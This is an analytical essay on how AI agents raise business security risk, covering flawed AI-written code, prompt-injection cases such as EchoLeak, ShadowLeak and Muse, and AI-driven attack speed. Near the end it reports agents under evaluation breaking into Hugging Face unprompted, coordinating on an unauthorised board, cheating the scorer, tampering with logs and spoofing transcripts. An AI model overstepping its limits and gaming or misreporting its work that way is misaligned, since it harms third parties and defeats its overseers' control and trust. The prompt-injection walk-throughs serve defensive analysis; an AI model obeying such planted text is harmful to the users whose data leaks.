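Some evidence suggests that skipping review affects how AI code turns out. Xia and Miller found that where a project's share of unreviewed merges was 10 percentage points higher, the rate at which developers changed or removed agents' lines, relative to human lines, was about 6% higher. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. They also found that when agents' share of a project's code rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction rose by about 8%. That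 fits a growing number of errors, but it also shows that people and agents were correcting them.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Agents can also help fix flaws sooner, including those people left behind years ago. This is the best reason to doubt that premise 4 will hold for long. If repairing code becomes as easy as writing it, a firm that triples its output can triple its repairs too. Its repair capacity would no longer be fixed, so its backlog would not have to grow without limit. AI could then reduce the total number of flaws even if its own code were worse than people's.

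In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested automatic repair with four Claude models. Each model wrote Python programs for 26 tasks that often lead to insecure code. A separate AI step looked for vulnerabilities in each program. Ordinary software then added repair advice and examples of known vulnerabilities from stored reference files, and the model that had written the program repaired it. Two conventional scanners counted the problems before and after repair. Over ten runs per model, the count fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the model also saw the scanners' original reports.

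The second result probably overstates how well the method works, because the scanners that supplied the reports also graded the repairs. A model could pass their checks without making the program safe. The grading also ignored whether the repaired program still worked. But all four models improved by this measure. Opus 4.8 improved the least because it started with the fewest findings to fix.

Depending on the model and the method, between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced at least one type of finding that wasn't there before. The overall reductions already include these new findings, so repair was still clearly worthwhile, but they add work. If one repair in five adds a new flaw, a firm that needs a net reduction of 40 flaws a month has to make and check 50 repairs.

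Agents' earlier security work on real projects had a similar problem. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 such pull requests made up to the summer of 2025. Maintainers had merged 52% of them, closed 32% without merging and left the rest open. A scanner found new security issues in 104 of the 675 (15.4%), with a median of three among those 104.

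About 36% of the new findings were inefficient text-search patterns. An attacker may be able to stop a program by sending it text that takes an extremely long time to match against such a pattern. Others were more familiar flaws, such as path traversal and unsafe shell commands. Maintainers merged many of the flawed pull requests, though the one with the most findings, 109, never got through review. Rabbi and colleagues selected pull requests by their descriptions and didn't test whether each one fixed the intended problem, so their results don't give a success rate for repairs. The results do show that a security repair needs as much review as any other change.

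After a repair is merged, businesses still have to install it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Google DeepMind's CodeMender and the systems that came out of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge all aim to find or repair flaws at scale. Their benefit to businesses depends on how many flaws they find, how many of those the maintainers fix, and how many of the fixes businesses install. A programme can find many flaws even if very few are repaired. If a programme found 1,000 flaws, maintainers fixed 600 and a particular firm installed 300 of the fixes, that firm would still be running software with 700 known flaws.

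Researchers find repairs as hard to attribute to AI as flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for signs of coding agents in the fixes behind GitHub's reviewed security advisories, but treats matches only as candidates because the records depend on what developers declare. Undeclared AI use may therefore hide some of the repairs AI makes as well as some of the flaws it introduces.

Agents may already be fixing many of each other's bugs. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the bug fixes that changed agent-written lines. People made the rest, so repairs still depend heavily on staff who are already short of time. In public software, AI-made flaws are accumulating overall, but it's unclear whether the total number of vulnerabilities is rising.

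### Settings and permissions

Much less is known about the errors agents leave in settings, such as permissions that let anyone in the company change a finance folder. Researchers mostly can't find these errors by studying repositories. Liu and colleagues excluded configuration files, and an agent that changes a folder's permissions directly leaves no commit to inspect.

*AI Code in the Wild* used a detector that attributed 9.65% of configuration and data files to AI, compared with 34% of files containing a program's core logic. If that is accurate, people were still writing most configuration and data files themselves. But the researchers had removed configuration files from the human half of their test data, so the detector's accuracy on such files is unknown. The data also covers only public projects and ends in mid-2025.

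Wrong permissions may last longer than wrong code. Programmers often rewrite code, and a flaw may disappear when someone replaces the whole file for an unrelated reason. Someone editing an expense report, however, has little reason to change the permissions of the folder that contains it. An agent can also change permissions in the middle of a task, so the change may not go through review.

On the other hand, wrong permissions can be much easier to find and fix than software flaws. A short script can list every folder that the whole company can edit, and an administrator can restrict access to one in seconds without breaking a program. Some firms also keep their settings in files that colleagues review like code. The model of open flaws may give these firms a better result for settings than for software, if someone runs the check and knows which folders are meant to be open.

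A business could measure this itself by saving a list of its permissions every night, noting when each unnecessary one appeared and disappeared, and recording whether a person or an agent made the change. The last step is often impossible when agents share employees' accounts.

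## Attackers who steer the agent

The second route to harm needs no leftover flaw, because an attacker who steers the agent can use the access it already has.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect usage statistics, Tymshare let the compiler write to files in the system directory where the compiler was stored. That directory also held the billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

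The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. It ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an assistant that drafts letters to suppliers may be harmless until someone connects it to the payment system.

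Some agents closely resemble Hardy's compiler. Goel describes a company-wide agent that helps developers and has its own credentials for the firm's source code. An employee who isn't allowed to open a project can ask the agent to fetch its code, and so can anyone who has stolen that employee's password.

Hardy's solution was a reference that both names a file and carries the permission to use it. A user without such a reference for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it. This works because the compiler's code keeps its two jobs separate, so each can use its own reference. A language model doesn't keep its sources separate in this way, so a tool call doesn't reliably show whether the clerk's request or a line on a receipt caused it.

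In a prompt injection, an attacker takes advantage of this by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. An ordinary access check won't stop the attack, because the clerk's account has permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

### Why there is no structural fix

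Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which text that a user types becomes part of a database query. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. The article is for security specialists who assume that the two problems have similar solutions.

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the user's text and sends the text separately. The database treats that text as a value, so if a user types a command into a box for customer names, the database searches for a customer with that name.

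A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces into which software divides text, and predicts the next one. Developers can label the untrusted parts, train the model to give them less weight, or scan them for suspicious phrases. These measures can make attacks harder, but David C points out that they add a distinction the model itself doesn't enforce. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can always reword the instruction. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

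A clerk can also be fooled into paying a convincing fake invoice, and no programming technique can prevent that, yet businesses still employ clerks. The lack of a complete fix is therefore not enough reason to reject agents, but it does mean a business should decide in advance what losses it could accept. David C's test is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. If the worst result would be unacceptable, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

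### Three capabilities that permit theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent lacks any one of them, the attacker finds nothing worth taking, can't reach the model, or can't get the data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

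- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes to records. An attacker can use such changes to do harm without receiving any data. Suppose a line on an invoice makes an agent replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The agent might pass a test for data theft because it has sent nothing out, but the next payment would go to the attacker.

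The table applies the test to three typical agents.

| Agent | Untrusted text it may read | Private data it may reach | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Messages from strangers | The rest of the mailbox | New emails |
| Coding agent | Documentation, outside packages, public bug reports | Source code and keys | Network commands and published code |
| Assistant that can only read | Emails and shared documents | The user's files | Links and images in its answers |

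The email assistant has all three capabilities almost by definition. Meta suggests letting it read only messages from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check its drafts to anyone other than trusted recipients. The last option is the most practical for a finance clerk, because most invoices come from outside the company and an assistant that can't see the accounts would be of little use. Even then, the assistant could mislead the clerk, for example by giving the wrong bank details in a summary.

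The coding agent is harder to restrict. In an example from Goel, an attacker hides instructions in a project's documentation, and the agent runs the suggested commands as part of its analysis. The commands inherit the credentials in the agent's environment and send them to the attacker. Sandboxing the agent may not be enough if it can start a deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases software, because the pipeline often runs outside the sandbox with much broader permissions.

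Meta would filter everything an internal coding agent reads by who wrote it. That could work for a company's own code, but programmers constantly use packages and documentation written by outsiders. Meta also allows an agent to browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This blocks theft at that stage, but any hostile text from the web stays in the prompt. If the agent can then write code, the attacker might get it to add a vulnerability that the attacker could later exploit to steal data.

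The rule applies only "within one session", which leaves another gap because planted text can end up in an agent's saved notes. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note about it, and follow that note on Tuesday when it has access to the accounts. Each session would obey the rule by itself. To close the gap, the business would have to treat any note from the first session as untrusted input in the second.

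The software that displays a read-only agent's answers can give the agent a way to send data out, even though this kind of agent seems the safest of the three.

### EchoLeak, from email to leak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. In general terms, it worked like this:

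1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. The wording looked like a normal request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant emails and files and added them, including the attacker's email, to the prompt.
3. The model followed the planted instructions and wrote an answer containing an image link. The link's address included confidential details from the prompt. Another filter was supposed to remove external links, but it didn't recognise the form this one took.
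4. The employee's software tried to display the image. It could load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. Through that service, the request reached the attacker's server with the confidential details in it.

Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, and the employee didn't click on anything. The email also contained an instruction for the model not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. An agent is truly read-only only if the software around it doesn't load images or open addresses that the model has composed.

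Only part of this chain depended on fooling the model. The attack also exploited ordinary software flaws in the link filter and the list of approved sites. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May 2025 without solving prompt injection. Willison observes that vendors usually respond this way, by blocking the route the data takes out. That is sensible, but the model remains just as easy to fool.

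A year later, the security firm Varonis found another way to steal data through the same product. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that an attacker could have combined three bugs to take emails, calendar entries and files. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so warnings about suspicious sites were unlikely to help. Microsoft rated the vulnerability, called SearchLeak, as critical in June 2026.

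EchoLeak's main advance was that the victim didn't need to click anything. Reddy and Gujral also describe it as the first case in which prompt injection took data from a production system, which seems too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot vulnerability, discovered in February 2024, in which a hostile email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Willison lists similar problems in other products from 2023 onward.

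The attackers in Reddy and Gujral's paper were researchers, so "real-world" in its title refers to the product. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, and there was no public evidence of a campaign against real victims.

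The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring. ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own monitoring might have missed it. The vendor has the best records of such attacks, but also an interest in finding no victims. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are therefore strong evidence that attackers can use prompt injection to steal data through widely used products, but they give little indication of how often criminals try.

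### Success rates and repeated attempts

Goel measured how often planted instructions worked on a simple agent without defences. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start pipelines. When a project's files contained hostile instructions, it behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The model is also a year old, and commercial agents have filters and approval prompts that this one lacked, so the result doesn't give the success rate against a current product.

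Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. The table shows the chance of at least one success at three hypothetical rates, assuming that attempts are independent, as in the earlier example of thirty open flaws.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
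| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attacker can easily make a thousand attempts by emailing a thousand employees whose assistants read their mail. This is why Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure. Businesses accept spam filters that miss some messages because a missed advertisement wastes only a few seconds, whereas a successful injection may expose a whole mailbox.

Real attempts aren't independent. An average of 1% could mean that every wording works once in a hundred tries, or that one wording in a hundred works every time and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed email is pointless, but an attacker who finds the right wording can use it against every customer with the same agent. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a test reports only the average. They also need to know how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could adapt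 after each failure.

An attacker with an account for the same product can also practise there first, so the business will see only the version of the attack that works. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises businesses to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. That may catch someone who experiments on the business itself, but not someone who has practised elsewhere.

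Meta pays researchers who find flaws in Muse, its personal agent, and the results give a little evidence from a current product. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that by November 2026 Meta had received more than 630 submissions and accepted 64 as valid. This acceptance rate of about one in ten doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because a researcher may have tried hundreds of times before submitting anything, and many of the findings weren't prompt injections.

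A researcher earned $90,000 for one of the prompt injections. They built a web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool, and the agent then took actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its detectors now recognise the original attack and 100 variations, though attackers could phrase the instructions in many more ways. eWEEK notes that nobody outside the company has confirmed Meta's claim, and that Meta hasn't published how often the detectors block harmless pages.

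### The Muse vulnerability of September 2026

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. It can read and send email, book travel, fill in forms and buy things, so it has all three capabilities that permit theft. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Each user has a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. The agent runs in an isolated part of it and doesn't see the real credentials for the user's other accounts. A separate program called Sentinel controls the agent's contact with the outside world. This containment should limit what a hostile email can achieve.

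Two weeks later, a vulnerability in another part of the product became public. On 17 September Meta had released a Mac app that could, with the user's permission, read local files, messages, notes and calendars. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed that malware on the same Mac could take over the agent. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the malware changed an undocumented setting so that Muse sent its dictation traffic, along with the token used to control the agent, to the wrong server. Wardle then used the agent to find the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

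Anyone who holds the token can give the agent orders as if they were its owner, so Wardle didn't need hidden text to steer it. The isolation on Meta's servers remained intact but was of limited help once the app had exposed the token.

Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta pointed out that the attack wasn't remote, since the attacker first needed software running on the victim's Mac. That limit is important, but Wardle noted that a scammer could get past it by persuading the user to paste a command. The attack was a demonstration, and Columbus reports no victims.

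A second flaw became public on 25 September. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* says the flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the user first had to ask Muse to process a link to a compromised page and then choose "allow" on a security notice. Meta lowered its severity rating after review and decided to make its warnings more prominent.

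Human approval was the last barrier in that attack. Meta's Rule of Two accepts approval as supervision, but cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. A clerk who has approved twenty harmless requests that morning may well approve a malicious one too.

Muse is a consumer product, but employees can connect it to their work accounts. Columbus found no central console where a company's security staff could see what Muse does, and no sign that Meta offered them records of its activity. Many companies watch for new connections made through OAuth, a common way to give one service access to another. If an employee gives Muse an API key instead, no OAuth connection appears, and the company has to look for signs of Muse in the records of the service that issued the key. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* raises a similar concern about employees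 who keep company information on their own phones.

### Malware that uses an installed agent

Malware on the clerk's computer can normally open any file the clerk can. If all the valuable data is in ordinary folders on that computer, the malware gains little by also using the clerk's agent.

But the agent may have access that the malware lacks. On a Mac, an app needs the user's permission to read certain kinds of data, and a user may have granted Muse access to messages and calendars. Wardle's program took over the agent without any special permissions of its own, and the agent then reached a different device. A business agent might similarly connect a laptop to the company's customer database. The concern Signal's Meredith Whittaker raised about agents gathering data from many apps also applies here, because an attacker has to take over only one program to reach all of that data.

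Using the agent can also save the attacker work. A conventional program that steals passwords needs a list of places to look and patterns to match. An attacker could instead ask the agent in plain language to find credentials and contracts, and it would adapt the search to whatever was on the computer. A monitoring system might classify these actions as normal work by a trusted program.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malicious code searched developers' computers for passwords and keys, and instructed AI coding agents installed there to help. The attack did not depend on any earlier mistake by the agents.

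Stealing an agent's stored credentials is simpler and doesn't require manipulating the model. Malware running under the user's account may be able to copy the agent's tokens as easily as any other file. A token that controls the agent may give the thief access to everything the owner has connected to it, while a token for a single service gives access only to that service. Either may keep working from another computer after the company removes the malware, until it expires or someone cancels it.

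## Fast automated attacks on business IT

An attacker can use a flaw or a stolen token only until the business fixes the flaw or cancels the token. Premise 5 is that automated attackers find and use agents' remaining flaws faster than businesses fix them. Testing this premise requires choosing which attackers to compare with which businesses.

### The threat model

A threat model states who might attack, what they want and can do, and how well the defender can respond. For the clerk's employer, a medium-sized firm, a reasonable one might be:

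| Element | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Copy payroll and supplier records, redirect payments or lock files for ransom |
| Starting access | An internet connection, and perhaps one employee's stolen password |
| Skill | Can install and run free attack software, but can't find new kinds of flaw by hand |
| Budget | A few hundred dollars of computing per target |
| Time | Days or weeks, with other targets available if this one proves difficult |
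| Defender's detection | Software that raises alerts at any hour, and a small team that reads them in office hours |
| Defender's response | About an hour to decide to disconnect an important system, and longer at night |

Which flaws matter depends on the access an attacker starts with. Anyone with an internet connection can reach a careless file path on a public website, but a finance folder that an agent has opened to the whole company is useful only to someone who already has an employee's password.

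Attackers with little skill and money are much more dangerous than they were a few years ago because they can now download agentic offensive frameworks. These programs let a language model operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and choose the next step. Their developers meant them for authorised security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of commercial ones. The security firm Infrawatch has found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though some of those presumably belong to legitimate testers.

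Criminals don't always have the best models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But AISI warns that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the leading models' more recent jumps.

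The response in the table is slow because it depends on people. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. Firms can't simply hand that decision to software. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers because they risk breaking the systems they protect. A firm that accidentally crashes its own payroll server may be unable to pay its staff, while an attacker who crashes it loses little.

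Premise 5 is mainly about criminals, for whom speed is often worth the risk of discovery. A foreign intelligence service would need a different threat model because it has more skill and money and may prefer to stay hidden for months.

### Three measures of speed

People most often compare repair times with the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that this time averaged minus seven days in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *M-Trends 2026 report* (2026). The figure is negative because attackers often used a flaw before its disclosure or before a patch existed. Individual times can vary widely around such an average. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after disclosure and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though defenders had some warning of nine of the ten flaws.

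Jason Hiner writes in the newsletter The Deep View that, according to the latest report from the security company CrowdStrike, attackers go after 88% of known flaws within two days. The figure presumably covers only the flaws that attackers use at all, because they ignore most published ones.

Both figures are based on the first attack anywhere in the world, and a particular firm may be attacked weeks later or never. They also concern flaws in products that many firms share, whereas an over-permissive folder inside one company has no disclosure date and no patch. Neither figure measures how long an attacker takes to find a flaw after it appears, which is the relevant interval for most of the errors that agents leave in settings. The nearest evidence is the NCSC's warning, in UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, that attackers can now take minutes to find weaknesses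 that might have gone unnoticed for years.

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to spread from the first computer to a second. For criminal intrusions, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026). The company calls this a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The average excludes attackers whom firms stopped at the first computer, since they have no breakout time.

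Mandiant's hand-off time, which is easy to confuse with breakout time, is the time between an intruder's first entry and the transfer of access to a second criminal group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*. Such a short gap suggests that the two groups had arranged the transfer in advance. It doesn't show how quickly the second group did any damage, or whether AI was involved.

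There is no standard measure for the length of a whole attack. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion investigated by CrowdStrike in which data theft began within four minutes of entry, though this is a single case and probably an extreme one. Mandiant reports dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before someone notices. The median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Google Cloud attributes the rise to spies and insiders who prefer to stay hidden, so it doesn't show that attackers got slower. Still, a typical victim in Mandiant's data took two weeks to notice the intruder, far longer than a fast attacker needs.

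All these figures come from companies that sell protection, and cover only the cases those companies saw. M-Trends covers only Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, and firms tend to hire outside investigators for serious incidents. The figures are more reliable as trends within one company's data than as estimates for an average business. Most also describe 2025, before the strongest current models existed.

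### The race between discovery and repair

A simple model combines attack speed and repair speed. Suppose a vulnerability has just appeared. Attackers find and use it at a constant rate *a*, so their chance of doing so in a short interval *dt* is *a dt*, however long the flaw has existed. Defenders remove it at a constant rate *r*. The average waiting time is 1/*a* for an attack and 1/*r* for a repair.

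The chance that neither side has found the flaw by time *t* is e^(−(a+r)t). Attackers win at time *t* if the flaw has survived until then and they find it in the next instant. Adding up these chances over all times gives

P(attackers first) = ∫₀^∞ a·e^(−(a+r)t) dt = a/(a+r).

If repair takes 30 days on average, attackers who need an average of 300 days finish before the repair 9% of the time, and attackers who need 10 days do so 75% of the time. The table gives the chance for other combinations.

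| Attackers' average time | Repair averages 90 days | Repair averages 30 days | Repair averages 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| 30 days | 75% | 50% | 19% |
| 10 days | 90% | 75% | 41% |
| 1 day | 99% | 97% | 88% |

A firm's odds of repairing a flaw before attackers exploit it depend only on the ratio of its repair time to their attack time. If attackers become 30 times faster, the firm has to repair flaws 30 times faster to keep the same odds. AI-assisted repair could help, but only with flaws the firm knows about.

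Premise 5 requires attackers to exploit most flaws before firms fix them, but attackers can do serious damage by exploiting very few. In the earlier example, a firm had thirty open flaws, each lasting three months on average and each with a 1% chance of exploitation. In this model, a 1% chance means attackers would need about 24 years on average to find a particular flaw. If automation made them ten times faster, the chance per flaw would rise to about 9%, and the chance of a breach through at least one of the thirty would rise from 26% to 94%. Premise 5 would still be false for the typical flaw, because the firm would fix more than nine in ten before attackers exploited them.

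Attackers also find flaws faster as a group when there are more of them, because the rates of independent attackers add. If ten groups would each take 300 days on average to find a given flaw, the first to find it will take 30 days on average. If repair also takes 30 days on average, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before it is fixed rises from 9% with one group to 50% with ten. This increase in numbers may be the more important effect of automation. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be so few that they concentrated on valuable targets, whereas agents can also examine an obscure firm's old web addresses and custom programs.

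The formula assumes that both rates are constant, that the two sides act independently, that both clocks start together and that attackers use a flaw as soon as they find it. Each assumption can fail, and some failures matter a lot:

- Repairs may follow a schedule. If a firm fixes every flaw after exactly 30 days and attackers average 10, they win 95% of the time instead of 75%, because the firm never fixes anything early.
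- Repair times may vary widely. If half of a firm's flaws last 2 days on average and the other half 58, the overall average is still 30 days, but attackers who average 10 days win only about 51% of the races. Nearly all their wins come from the slow half.
- Attackers may have a head start. If they know about a flaw for a week before anyone can repair it, attackers who average 10 days win 88% of the time.
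- Publicity can speed up both sides at once, so the attackers' and defenders' times are not independent.

Actual repair times are longer than 30 days for at least some important flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations in the telecommunications company Verizon's annual breach study had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued vulnerabilities in their systems. The median repair time was 32 days the previous year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), and it rose by almost two weeks, to about six weeks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

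In the constant-rate model, a median fix time of six weeks corresponds to an average of about two months. About 98% of the time, attackers who needed a day would exploit a flaw before a firm that slow had fixed it. That percentage is a reasonable warning about well-known flaws that attackers already exploit in internet-facing products, but it would be wrong to apply it to every incorrect permission an agent leaves on an internal folder.

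### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying those affected.

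Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that the attackers persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, and AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a rate no person could match. But the model also produced findings that were false or already public, so the attackers had to check its results.

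The human share of the work roughly limits how much AI can speed up such a campaign. If AI did 80% to 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the whole attack would be five to ten times faster. This is an approximation, because AI's share of the tasks may not match its share of the time, and checking false results adds work.

The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, so the campaign is evidence that AI can do most of the work of an attack, but not that such attacks usually succeed. The main source is also Anthropic, which sells the product the attackers misused.

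### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI was testing them at the time on ExploitGym, an evaluation of cyberattack skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack.

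Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, then worked for days to get the scoring system to accept it. Some tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked to find out how the scorer worked.

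For premise 5, the number of agents may matter more than the speed of each one. A criminal group would struggle to hire 700 people, but it can run 700 copies of a model if it can pay for the computing. The copies also shared what they learned, so a discovery by one could save the others from repeating the work. In the race formula, this raises the attackers' rate even if no single agent improves.

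The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary crime because the agents had a leading AI company's models and computing resources, and their goal was not financial. Their success also does not mean that they found a flaw left by another agent.

It also shows why a firm shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of an attack. According to noze, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

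Hiner reports that Anthropic's Claude models also breached three real companies' systems during tests, through weak passwords and exposed services, and that none of the companies detected it. The models needed no new technique, which suggests that an ordinary weakness can be enough for an automated attacker.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Later in 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's systems under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, information about salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

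Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems and obtained contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not accessed source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

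Cathedral presents the result as a warning that flaws in ordinary business software can expose even very advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's story, Cathedral replies that it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice.

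Cathedral first spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's own software, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. TechRadar says people made those first attempts and Cathedral then deployed the agents. If both accounts are right, Cathedral switched from people to agents and from Anthropic's software to other companies' software at about the same time. The attack may have taken under 12 hours because the agents were much better than the people, or because the other companies' software was much easier to enter.

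Same-day detection is fast compared with Mandiant's two-week median, but Cathedral had already reached confidential data by then. Both companies also have commercial reasons to describe the event as they do. Cathedral sells cyber operations, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest test

Controlled tests can provide a fair count of failed attacks, which real incidents rarely allow. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in.

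In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken control of the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, which would still be very high.

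Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

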